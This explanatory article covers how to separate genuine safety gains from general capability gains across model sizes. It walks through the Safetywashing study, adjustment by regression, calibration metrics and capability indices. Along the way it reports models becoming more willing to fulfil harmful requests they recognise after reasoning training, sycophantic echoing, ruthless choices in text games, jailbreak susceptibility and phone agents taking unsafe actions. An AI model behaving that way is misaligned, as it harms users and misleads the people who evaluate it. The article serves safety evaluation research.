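# Controlling for general capability when attributing safety changes across model sizes

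## Whether a safety gain is only a capability gain

Developers and outside testers measure a language model's safety partly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items such as harmful requests the model should refuse. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) showed across dozens of models that results on many of these benchmarks also improve as models become more capable. The title refers to presenting such a capability improvement as a safety improvement. To control for general capability, an analyst uses statistics to estimate how much safer a model should look because of its greater capability alone, and credits a training method only with the remainder. The estimate is easiest to make when a developer has applied one method to several models of the same family that differ in size.

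In a hypothetical case, a developer has five sizes of one model, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is the usual measure of its size). The developer gives all five the same extra training in mathematical reasoning, with no safety content. Before and after this training, the developer gives each model a set of general ability tests, which yield a capability score from 0 to 100, and then 100 harmful requests.

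| Model size | Capability before | Refusals before | Capability after | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 20 | 51 | 26 | 55 |
| 1.5B | 30 | 54 | 38 | 60 |
| 3B | 40 | 62 | 50 | 69 |
| 7B | 50 | 70 | 60 | 75 |
| 14B | 60 | 73 | 70 | 79 |

After reasoning training, refusal rates rose by four to seven percentage points at every model size. Capability also rose at every size, and the larger models already refused more before the training. The increase in refusals therefore doesn't by itself show that reasoning training makes models safer.

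Real results are often the opposite of those in the table. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) switched the written reasoning of Qwen3 models on and off and got more unsafe answers with it on, at all four sizes they tried. Switching reasoning on or off doesn't change a model's parameters, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of training, but it is a reason not to assume the table shows the usual outcome.

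### Three explanations

The extra refusals could come from better understanding, which is the capability explanation. Some harmful requests are disguised as homework questions or fiction, and a weak model answers them because it doesn't recognize their purpose. A more capable model recognizes the purpose and refuses, though its willingness to help with requests it knows are harmful has not changed.

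A model may also look cautious because it is unable to produce a relevant action or coherent answer. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for agents that operate a phone, using 700 risky moments collected from real phone sessions. In one, the user has asked for a song, but playing it requires a paid subscription. The safe action is to stop and ask the user, and the unsafe one is to tap "subscribe". An agent that taps somewhere irrelevant also does no harm, but without showing any judgment.

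Two of the eight agents that Tang and colleagues tested, AutoGLM 9B and Gemini 3.1 Pro, took the unsafe action about equally often, in 9.5% and 10.4% of cases. But Gemini chose the safe action in 62.0% of cases, while AutoGLM did so in 19.0% and did nothing useful in the remaining 71.5%. They also withheld the screenshots from several models on 200 of the cases. This made the models look safer because the average rate of unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, but the rate of useless actions rose from 35.3% to 77.0%.

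Reasoning training could also make a model appear safer than it is. It makes the model write more before it answers, so the model may reach its length limit without giving an answer, and a careless grader that finds nothing harmful will record a refusal. Latif and colleagues guard against this by reporting the share of responses that contain an answer.

The third explanation is a change in propensity, which *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines as what a system tends to do, in contrast to what it can do. On this account, the models understand the requests no better than before but are more disposed to refuse them. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) bases its measurement framework on the observation that too much of a propensity can do damage, as can too little. For example, a model that declines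 to explain how to kill a frozen computer process is too disposed to refuse.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) present fairly direct evidence in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that a model's understanding of harm is distinct from its disposition to refuse. In three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they found one direction in the internal activations that tracks whether a request is harmful and another that tracks whether the model will refuse. They then took harmless instructions, appended a question asking whether the instruction could cause harm, and pushed the activations along each direction separately. Pushing along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from no to yes, while pushing along the refusal direction left the answer at no even though it made the models more likely to refuse.

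Models can also comply with requests they recognise as harmful. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, tested open models that had undergone reasoning training on harmless mathematics or code. These models complied with most harmful requests, while the models they were trained from had complied with very few. Yet they still labelled nearly all of the same requests correctly as safe or unsafe. Greater capability can therefore explain little of a safety gain on blatantly harmful requests, because recognition is already close to perfect. It is a more plausible explanation where the harm is harder to see.

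### Why the source of a gain matters

A safety gain that comes with capability should appear again in the next larger model, whether or not anyone works on safety. Ren and colleagues therefore conclude that if a benchmark measures a real safety property but also tracks general capability closely, more capable models will probably improve on it anyway, and safety researchers would do better to work on problems that persist as models grow. This forecast holds only as long as developers keep scaling up the same broad class of models.

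A safety property that is unrelated to capability will not improve just because models become more capable. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests for risky tendencies in models acting as agents, seems to measure such a property. It compares models' safety on the test with their ratings on LMArena, where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, and finds almost no correlation (about 0.10, where 1 would be a perfect match). Some of the most highly rated models were among the least safe. Developers would need to train models directly for the safe behaviour rather than wait for more capable ones.

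Later training can remove safety behavior that a developer trained into a model. Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a particular task, often does this by accident. According to *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), which draws on earlier experiments, fine-tuning on harmless data that contains no refusals typically increases unsafe answers steeply, sometimes after as few as 100 examples. Repairing the damage can also take few examples. Yong and Bach restored refusals in one model of 7 billion parameters by adding 50 examples of safety reasoning to its training data. But a developer has to know that a repair is needed, and so has to know which of its safety results depend on deliberate training.

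### The terms of the test

A size ladder is a set of models from one family that differ mainly in their number of parameters, and each model is a rung. Researchers use a ladder to keep other factors constant. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses seven rungs of the Qwen2.5 family that share one architecture and range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

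In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, a rule scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In reasoning RL, the attempts are answers to checkable problems, and the model writes out its reasoning before each answer. If a model writes eight solutions to one problem and two are right, training shifts it towards those two and away from the other six. Tan and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0 for anything else, a kind of reward that does not measure safety.

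A benchmark score is one number that summarizes a model's results, usually the percentage of items it got right. For example, a model that refuses 70 of 100 harmful requests scores 70. Some safety benchmarks count failures instead, so an analyst first subtracts the failure rate from 100 so that a higher score means a safer model. A model that gives in to 30% of attacks therefore gets a safety score of 70.

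A rank correlation measures how similarly two scores rank the same models. It runs from +1 (identical order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (reversed order). Before training, the five models in the table have the same order on capability and refusals, so the correlation is +1. If the 3B and 7B models swapped places on refusals alone, it would drop to 0.9. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of +0.60 across 20 models between results on two knowledge tests and success at multi-step retail tasks. A safety benchmark's capability correlation is the rank correlation between models' scores on that benchmark and their general capability scores.

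A rank correlation depends only on order, so it would still be +1 in the table if each model refused just one more request than the next smaller one. A regression line shows how much refusals rise with capability. It is the straight line that fits a set of points most closely, meaning that it has the smallest total of squared vertical distances from them. For the five models before training, with capability on the horizontal axis and refusals on the vertical axis, the line rises by 0.6 refusals per point of capability, a figure called the capability slope. The line can also be used to predict refusals for models that are not on the graph. For a model with a capability score of 50, it predicts about 68.

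### The test

With these terms the test fits in one sentence: do the trained models lie above the line that relates safety to capability in the untrained ones? ("Untrained" is shorthand for models that have not yet had the reasoning RL. They have had everything else.)

In the table, all five models stay close to the line after training. Reasoning RL raised the 3B model's capability score from 40 to 50, where the line predicts 68 refusals, and the model made 69. The other four are also within a point and a half of the line, two above it and two below. The average raw change (refusals after training minus refusals before) is 5.6. After subtracting the change that the capability gain predicts at each size, the average is 0.3. Almost all of the improvement is therefore what one would expect from models that had become this much more capable by any means. If the 3B model had refused 80 requests,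 it would have been 12 above the line, and capability could not have explained that difference.

The same problem arose with image classifiers before it arose with chatbots. Researchers claimed to have made a model robust because it did better on unfamiliar photographs, but often it did better on all photographs. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two models. One has 80% accuracy on the standard test and 75% on the unfamiliar photographs, and the other has 90% and 76%. The second model is one point more accurate on the unfamiliar photographs, but its accuracy drops by 14 points between the two tests, while the first model's drops by only five. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a line relating the two accuracies across 78 ordinary models, and called a model's height above that line its "effective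 robustness".

They also found that a method can place models above the line and still lower their accuracy on the test. On one test built from neighbouring video frames, classifiers hardened against adversarial attacks were on average 6.7 points above the line. But the hardening reduced ordinary accuracy so much that, for models of one common design, accuracy on the test was 8.5 points lower than without it. A useful method should show a gain in both the raw change and the adjusted one.

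In the safety version, a model above the line has gained more safety than its capability predicts, but the excess could still arise because the model is unable to answer competently, so somebody has to read the answers or at least count the empty and garbled ones. The comparison also assumes that capability gained through reasoning RL brings as much safety as the same amount gained through size, which may not be true. In the experiments of Tan and colleagues, RL on mathematics improved results on unseen mathematics problems but barely changed those on code and science, whereas a larger model is usually better at all three.

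Since the five models in the example fall on the line, the developer should not list the reasoning recipe among its safety measures, and it should spend its safety budget on a property that does not improve with size. It can still tell customers that the new models refuse more. If the models had landed well above the line with coherent refusals, the developer would want to find out which part of the recipe was responsible, keep that part, and rerun the safety benchmark after every later round of fine-tuning. If they had landed above the line because of failed answers, the developer would need a better grader. It should also worry somewhat about the next larger model because, as Tang and colleagues point out, this kind of harmlessness may disappear as soon as a model gets better at acting.

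## The safetywashing study and the objections to it

Safety researchers often debate which problems more capable models will solve by themselves. For attacks that trick a model, some argue that no true superintelligence would fall for a trivial trick, while others point out that optical illusions fool even intelligent people. Ren and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, printed such verbal arguments for several areas of safety research under the label "dubious" and then measured whether benchmark scores in those areas rose with capability. Both sides were partly right about attacks, because scores rose with capability on some attack benchmarks but not on others.

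### How the study measured capability

The study covers 26 chat models and 27 base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. All were available for download, and they ranged from 0.5 to 180 billion parameters. Ren and colleagues tested each model on twelve ability benchmarks. These include MMLU, which contains exam questions from many subjects, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MedQA (medical exam questions). The rest range from logic puzzles to common sense.

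They then reduced each model's twelve results to one number. They rescaled the benchmarks so that all had the same average and spread across the models. Then they used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the rescaled scores that varies most across the models, with the overall size of the weights fixed. A model's value on that sum, the first principal component, is its capability score. Among chat models, the scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen1.5 to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. Zero is the average of the set, so a score is meaningful only relative to the other models in it.

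This one number accounts for 70.8% of the variance in benchmark results among the chat models and 78.3% among the base models. The benchmark weights probably matter little. In the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a LessWrong summary of the study, co-author adamk guessed that a plain average of the benchmarks would give very similar results.

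For each safety benchmark, Ren and colleagues set the sign of the scores so that higher meant safer, then computed their rank correlation with the capability scores. They did the same with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. This is a useful check because it doesn't depend on the choice of capability benchmarks. Where developers had not published the figure, the researchers estimated it as 6 × parameters × training tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). By this formula, a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens took about 8.4 × 10²² operations to train. The researchers could get a figure for 21 of the 26 chat models. The base models fell in almost the same order by compute as by capability score, with a correlation of 96.5%.

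### What it found

Ren and colleagues print correlations as percentages, so 78.7% is a correlation of 0.787. The table gives eight of their results.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Capability correlation, chat models | Compute correlation, chat models | Capability correlation, base models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Another model rates its conversation highly | 78.7% | 79.8% | 64.2% |
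| ETHICS | It recognizes everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% | 70.3% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% | 69.7% |
| GPQA | It answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% | 77.2% | 80.4% |
| Human jailbreaks | It resists prompts written to talk it out of refusing | −31.4% | −15.2% | −79.2% |
| Sycophancy | It does not echo the user's opinion | −66.8% | −66.8% | −65.6% |
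| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids ruthless behavior in text adventure games | −49.9% | −31.6% | −48.3% |
| WMDP biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% | −92.5% |

The list of safety benchmarks includes GPQA, which its makers proposed for experiments on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. The result for WMDP follows almost by definition, because the benchmark tests knowledge and its safety score counts wrong answers.

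To judge what counts as a high correlation, Ren and colleagues looked at pairs of tests that measure nearly the same thing. The mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, both American college admission tests, correlate at 81.5%. Their own ability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average among chat models. They call anything below 40% low but do not say how they derived that cut-off.

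The average of 67.5% is a slightly lenient standard, because a score that pools twelve tests contains less noise than any one of them and so tends to correlate more strongly with other measures. A stricter comparison uses each ability benchmark's correlation with the capability score, which ranges from 61.5% to 89.7% among chat models. ETHICS and TruthfulQA still pass, since both correlate more strongly with the capability score than four of the twelve benchmarks that went into it, including GSM8K.

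Ren and colleagues count around half of the safety benchmarks they examined as highly correlated with capability. A benchmark's name is a poor guide to whether it is one of them. ANLI and jailbreak resistance are both called adversarial robustness, but ANLI, a set of language questions that people wrote to fool earlier models, correlates at 81.5%, while jailbreak resistance correlates negatively. BBQ, a test of social bias, correlates at −37.3% on questions where the text leaves the answer open and at 76.8% on questions where the text settles it. The settled questions amount to reading comprehension, and BBQ's creators included them as a comparison for the open ones. The clearest real case of safetywashing in the study is that Google DeepMind, according to Ren and colleagues, nevertheless reported the settled questions as a safety metric for its Gemma models.

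*Safetywashing* also notes that ETHICS tests whether a model can recognize a moral consideration, whereas MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure propensities. It seems that knowledge improves with capability but good propensities do not. The paper warns against relying on this distinction for a benchmark whose correlation with capability hasn't been measured.

### Why two measures of calibration disagree

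A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it gets 70% of answers right when it is 70% sure. One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the actual outcome. Another is the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and compares each group's confidence with its accuracy. Lower is better for both, so Ren and colleagues reversed them before correlating them with accuracy on the same questions, which they used here in place of the capability score. On MMLU, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5% among chat models, and the RMS calibration error at only 20.1%.

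The reason is that the Brier score has two parts. Let c be the model's confidence in its chosen answer and p the share of answers at that confidence that are right. Then

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

The left-hand term measures calibration, and its square root is the RMS calibration error. The right-hand term, which statisticians call refinement, does not contain the model's confidence directly. It shrinks as p approaches 1, so a very accurate model gets a good Brier score almost regardless of how well its confidence reflects when it is likely to be wrong.

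| Model | Confidence | Answers right | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| B | 80% | 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Model B has a much better Brier score than model A, even though A is perfectly calibrated and B is underconfident by ten points. When models differ a lot in accuracy and little in calibration, the Brier score will mostly rank them by accuracy.

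Image classifiers gave nearly the same result (98.5% and 15.2%). The contrast is weaker on PIQA, a test of common sense about physical objects, where the RMS calibration error of chat models correlated with accuracy at 47.9%, above the study's limit for a low correlation. Tuning the models' temperature, a setting that makes all of a model's confidences more or less extreme, lowered the correlation to −7.0%.

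Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the Brier score may isolate calibration in comparisons of calibration methods on a single model, but they recommend the RMS calibration error even then. That advice suits comparisons of a model before and after reasoning RL. The training is meant to raise accuracy, so an improvement in the Brier score could come entirely from its refinement term.

### What the authors recommend

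"Safetywashing" asks anyone who publishes a safety benchmark to report its correlation with capability, and it asks developers not to claim a safety advance unless safety has improved more than capability gains alone would produce. The published version also asks researchers to prioritize metrics that do not correlate highly with scale. The paper proposes judging a new safety technique partly by whether it makes safety rise with scale from then on, because researchers no longer need to work on a problem that scaling solves.

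Ren and colleagues have little faith in the kind of statistical controls that a size ladder allows. They observe that early research on how well image classifiers handle blurred or noisy pictures used metrics that adjusted for ordinary accuracy, but later work moved away from them. They prefer benchmarks with the control built in, such as RMS calibration error, which is the Brier score without its refinement term. This is a fair worry about what developers will choose to publish, but it isn't a reason to avoid the adjustment when someone wants to know what a training method did. For many safety properties, nobody has found a formula that removes capability as neatly as in calibration.

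### Whether capability discredits an improvement

Later reviews have mostly repeated the finding without disputing it. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of risks for people who draft AI standards, lists the correlation as something that lets providers misrepresent better performance as better safety. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, cite it as another reason to doubt what safety scores measure. More pointed criticism appeared in the comments under the forum post.

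An obvious objection is that when a safety property improves with capability, it has still improved. Someone who gets fewer false answers from a new model has no reason to care whether the improvement came from the developer's safety team or its larger computers.

The authors accept more of this than the word "safetywashing" suggests. They expect such properties to keep improving and are content to leave them to capability researchers. In his replies to the comments, adamk says the ideal would be a training recipe that makes every safety property improve with capability. The authors object to how credit and money are assigned, because if a lab can count a larger model as safety research, less effort goes to the problems that larger models do not solve.

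They add that improvement on some safety benchmarks does not necessarily lower the total risk, because the same growth in capability brings more knowledge of weapons. Yu and colleagues similarly argue that GPT-5 is far more coherent and knowledgeable than GPT-2, but one might still judge it less safe because, unlike GPT-2, it could help design a weapon.

The objection is right about what matters to users, but it is not a reason to attribute a gain to the training method when any equally capable model would have shown the same gain.

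### Which models, and what caused what

A commenter called shash42 argued under the forum post that the correlations reflect the history of AI development more than the benchmarks themselves. Newer models are more capable, and they have probably also had more safety training, because more safety research existed when developers built them. Capability and safety would then rise together even if capability did nothing for safety. Similarly, if developers began to remove dangerous knowledge from their newest models, the correlation between WMDP scores and capability would turn positive. shash42 added that a benchmark's makers could deliberately lower its correlation by testing more models with special safety training.

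In reply, adamk agreed that the correlations do not show a causal connection and that they depend on the chosen models and ability benchmarks. He defended them as a practical starting point for asking which safety problems will persist as models grow. Some of the study's wording is less cautious. Its claim that scores on TruthfulQA, ETHICS and several other benchmarks can rise "simply by increasing the capabilities of the model" is causal.

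Base models provide a partial test of shash42's explanation because they have not had the later training in which developers usually teach a model to refuse. Among them, TruthfulQA still correlates with capability at 69.7%, ETHICS at 70.3% and GPQA at 80.4%, so that training alone does not explain the high correlations. For these benchmarks, shash42's explanation therefore does not rule out the causal reading, though other explanations remain possible, such as better training data in newer models.

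For jailbreaks, the correlation is −79.2% among base models but −31.4% among chat models. For plain harmful requests, it is −65.5% and −18.2%. A likely reason is that base models have little tendency to refuse, so when they fail to help, it is mostly because they can't, and this happens less often as they become more capable. Chat training adds refusals that don't depend on ability. Ren and colleagues write that using base models doesn't markedly change their analysis, which is true for most of the table above but not for its jailbreak row.

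The study's correlations are also imprecise because the sample has only 26 models. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 40% among 26 models has a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 68%. A benchmark at the upper limit of "low" might therefore follow capability about as closely as the ability benchmarks follow one another. The interval is 57% to 90% for MT-Bench and −63% to 8% for human jailbreaks. This uncertainty does not undermine the study's high correlations, but many of its low ones could be moderate. The true intervals are probably wider, because eight of the 26 chat models belong to the Qwen1.5 family and are not independent. Such checks are rare in the field. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, cites a review of 445 articles on language model benchmarks in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

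The correlations may also change as models improve. In a footnote to the post, adamk and colleagues write that TruthfulQA seemed to follow scale less closely among weaker models, and they predict the same for sycophancy. In the comments, adamk thought the method made most sense among models trained with the same mix of techniques, or even among models of one family. A size ladder meets this condition, though he did not propose one.

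### Correlation or slope

Another commenter, nostalgebraist, asked about a diagram in the study in which a benchmark counts as liable to safetywashing if its correlation and slope are both high. The methods section explains only the correlation. A rank correlation depends only on order, so it can be perfect even when scores differ too little for any developer to advertise the improvement. nostalgebraist suggested reporting either the correlation together with the spread of scores across models, or the slope alone, because the concern is whether the score rises a lot with capability.

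adamk largely agreed. The authors had preferred correlations, he wrote, because they wanted one standard measure for benchmarks with different scales. Where scores barely vary between models, he would expect a targeted safety method to stand out even if the correlation is high, though not always. MACHIAVELLI is a benchmark of this flat kind, with scores that changed little from model to model.

Adjusting a safety gain requires the capability slope, which also depends on the models. For TruthfulQA, Ren and colleagues found a slope of 38.2 among chat models and 30.8 among base models.

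### What a low correlation is worth

Ren and colleagues concede that a low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark good. A benchmark that gave each model a random score would have a correlation near zero, and one on which nearly all models score the same might too. On MoralChoice, a test of moral judgment, most models scored around 100%, so the ranking of the base models, which has a 25.8% correlation with capability, must rest partly on trivial differences in score.

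A test has *construct validity* if it measures what it is meant to measure. *EvalSafetyGap* separates several kinds of evidence for this. Scores should agree with those on tests of the same property, they should differ from those on tests of other properties, the items should cover the subject, and the results should predict behavior outside the test. A low correlation with capability provides only the second kind of evidence. A high correlation is also inconclusive because, as adamk and colleagues note, the benchmark may have failed to capture a property that does diverge from capability.

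Yu and colleagues show how much of the other evidence is missing. They read and classified 210 safety benchmarks, stopping when further ones revealed no new patterns. They advise treating their counts as indicative. Of these benchmarks, 81% test only for known risks with prepared prompts, and 68% consist of single exchanges. For 79%, the main or only result is a proportion, such as the share of harmful requests a model refused. Only 36 distinguish degrees of harm, and 14 of those justify their scale.

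A proportion of this kind can be a poor guide to harm, as Yu and colleagues' figures for Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model, show. The model refused 80.6% of sexual requests and 84.8% of requests involving violence or extremism, so it looks about equally safe on both. Yu and colleagues multiplied each failure rate by how common such requests are in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The estimated exposure was 11.5 per thousand queries for sexual content and 1.2 for violence, almost a tenfold difference. WildChat's users are not typical of all users, and the calculation ignores how serious each failure is. Even so, a five-point gain can mean very different amounts of protection in different categories, and controlling for capability does not change that.

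### From benchmarks to training methods

Ren and colleagues used correlations across models to classify benchmarks, which is a reasonable use of them. These correlations cannot show the effect of a training method, because the models come from different developers and differ in data, design and training as well as in capability, so no two of them differ only in the method.

Even on a size ladder, a rank correlation can miss a large effect. Suppose reasoning training had added 12 refusals at every size in the five-model example and left capability unchanged. The models would keep their order, so the rank correlation between capability and refusals would be +1 both before and after the training, but the regression line would show the change.

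The study contains a real example of this. Ren and colleagues found that RMS calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models, so the training that turns a base model into a chat model had apparently made calibration worse. Yet the correlation between calibration and accuracy was low in both groups, and they report no major change in it.

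## Choosing a measure of general capability

The regression uses one capability score for each model on the ladder, and the analyst has to choose which benchmarks go into it. Before reasoning RL, the choice makes little difference, because larger models of one family do better at nearly everything and almost any benchmark ranks them in the same order. But reasoning RL raises some abilities far more than others, so the size of the adjustment then depends on which abilities the score includes.

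Suppose an analyst has three benchmarks, one each for mathematics, knowledge and language, and standardizes each to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across a reference group of models. In this group, each pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.7. That is realistic, since Epoch AI, a research institute that collects benchmark results, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in its database, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

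Because the three correlations are equal, the first principal component gives every benchmark the same weight. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, so each weight is 1/√3, or about 0.577. The resulting score has a variance of 1 + 2 × 0.7 = 2.4. The three benchmarks have a total variance of 3, so the component explains 80% of it.

Suppose reasoning RL raises the mathematics score by 1.5 standard deviations and leaves the knowledge and language scores unchanged. The three-benchmark score rises by 0.577 × 1.5 = 0.87, while a knowledge-only score doesn't change. Suppose also that the training adds 6 refusals per 100 harmful requests, and that among models without reasoning RL, scoring one standard deviation higher on any single benchmark is associated with 4 more refusals per 100.

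| Capability score | Rise after training | Capability slope | Predicted change in refusals | Adjusted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 1.50 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| All three benchmarks | 0.87 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Knowledge only | 0.00 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 |

Capability accounts for the whole safety gain when it is measured by the mathematics score, and for none of it when measured by the knowledge score. The untrained models don't help decide which result is right. Their mathematics scores rise together with everything else, so all three scores predict refusals about equally well.

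### How unevenly reasoning RL raises benchmarks

Real training is nearly as lopsided as the example. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base with reasoning RL on mathematics problems alone. The table shows results from nine of their twelve tests.

| Benchmark | Subject | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Contest mathematics | 13.0 | 55.7 | 42.7 |
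| MATH500 | Contest mathematics | 60.4 | 87.8 | 27.4 |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad mathematics | 27.9 | 33.8 | 5.9 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 54.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 15.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 10.9 |
| HeadQA | Medicine | 37.6 | 40.2 | 2.6 |
| HaluEval | Hallucination | 35.7 | 40.7 | 5.0 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 0.8 |

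The average gain was 26 points on the four mathematics tests, 21 on the four that need other kinds of reasoning and 8 on the four that need little reasoning. Gains can differ even between tests with similar labels. An analyst who wanted a knowledge benchmark could reasonably pick either GPQA or HeadQA, and would record a large capability gain with one and almost none with the other.

The biggest gain, on ACPBench, is probably not mainly in planning. Two models that Huan and colleagues trained to imitate worked solutions to the same mathematics problems also jumped to about 69. A base model has not learned to answer questions in a set form, so it may have lost most of its points for format. If so, a capability score that includes such a test will count an ability the model already had as a gain from training.

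Huan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning on mathematics generalizes well, while training by imitation often makes a model forget other skills. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reports the same contrast for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. However, both experiments used Qwen models. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks their scores moved in opposite directions. An analyst therefore can't assume that a gain in mathematics brings a fixed gain on other tasks, and has to run every benchmark at every model size before and after training.

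Cheng and colleagues suggest that the training mostly changes which problem-solving strategies a model prefers. They collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from the Qwen model, both before and after training, and counted the distinct strategies. The average fell from 3.24 to 2.66 per question. If they are right, training improves performance on tasks where the favored strategies also work and worsens it on tasks that need a suppressed one.

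Whether capability rose can depend on how many attempts a model gets at each problem. Cheng and colleagues most often found that a trained model solved more problems than its base model on the first attempt but fewer when both had 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. If the safety test takes one answer per request, the capability tests should too.

### One benchmark or an average

A single benchmark is easy to run and explain, but it covers only one subject and a limited range of difficulty. On a test hard enough to separate a 7B model from a 14B one, models around 0.5B may all score near chance, even if their capabilities differ.

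A single benchmark also predicts other abilities less well than a combination of benchmarks does. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured in human working time. A capability estimate built from many benchmarks explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of this length. GPQA-Diamond alone explained 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%.

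The simplest composite is the average of standardized scores, which Wang and colleagues used with two knowledge tests. In the three-benchmark example, the average rises by 0.5 and has a capability slope of 5, so it predicts the same 2.5 refusals as the principal component. The average needs no fitted weights, so it is the natural default for a short ladder of model sizes.

Five rungs are a poor source for the averages and standard deviations that standardizing requires. Suppose all five score between 24% and 27% on a test with four answer options, where guessing yields 25%. Standardizing on the ladder makes these chance differences count as much as real differences on the other tests. A larger reference group avoids most of this problem, though a test on which every rung is guessing should be dropped anyway.

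An average also depends on how many tests cover each subject. If the analyst replaces the language test with a second mathematics test that rises as much as the first, the average rises by 1.0 instead of 0.5. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks commercial models, deals with this by fixing the weight of each category. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives knowledge work, coding, science and a general category 25% of the index each, however many tests each contains. Fixed weights also work for a ladder of model sizes, provided the tests are easy enough for the small models.

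### The first principal component

Principal component analysis gives more weight to benchmarks whose scores correlate strongly with those on the other benchmarks. It needs many more models than a ladder of model sizes has, and either a score for every model on every benchmark or a way to fill in the missing ones.

With enough models, the benchmarks' weights tend to be similar. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explained about half of the variance, and the twelve largest weights ranged from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, to 0.30 for GPQA-Diamond. This fits adamk's guess that a plain average would give much the same scores.

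Across five sizes of one model family, the first component will explain nearly all the variance simply because the models differ in size, so this is weak evidence that the benchmarks measure a common ability. A better check is parallel analysis, which compares the variance each component explains with the variance it would explain in a same-sized table of random numbers. When Wang and colleagues ran it on 18 models and five weakly correlated variables, no component explained more variance than expected from random data.

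Epoch AI offers two explanations for why one component dominates. Models may have a single underlying ability, so that improving it improves everything, or they may have many independent abilities that rise together only because developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark tables look about the same in both cases. The author leans slightly towards independent abilities because a weaker second component separated out models that were good at agentic tasks but poor at vision and mathematics, most of which were Anthropic's Claude models.

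If models have one underlying ability, a large gain in mathematics is a sign of general improvement. If their abilities are independent, training aimed at mathematics raises only that ability, and weights fitted to ordinary models no longer describe what has changed. The uneven gains in Huan and colleagues' experiment fit independent abilities better, though their model did improve on all twelve tests. Earlier analyses don't settle the question either. The *ADELE technical blog*, which discusses how to measure AI abilities, cites two from 2023, one that found three factors behind language models' scores and another that found one.

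### An index fitted by item response theory

An average treats ten percentage points as the same improvement anywhere on a benchmark. Item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams, does not. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula behind its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI):

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is how steeply scores on the benchmark rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The fitted values of C, D and α are those that best reproduce all the observed scores together. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

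ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a steepness of 0.21. By the formula, a rise from 50% to 60% corresponds to about 2 index points, while a rise from 85% to 95% corresponds to nearly 6. The index is useful for comparing models across sizes because the largest may score near the top of a benchmark, where they can gain only a few percentage points.

The models also don't all have to take the same tests. Ho and colleagues fitted the original version to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The current index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks and includes 90% uncertainty intervals.

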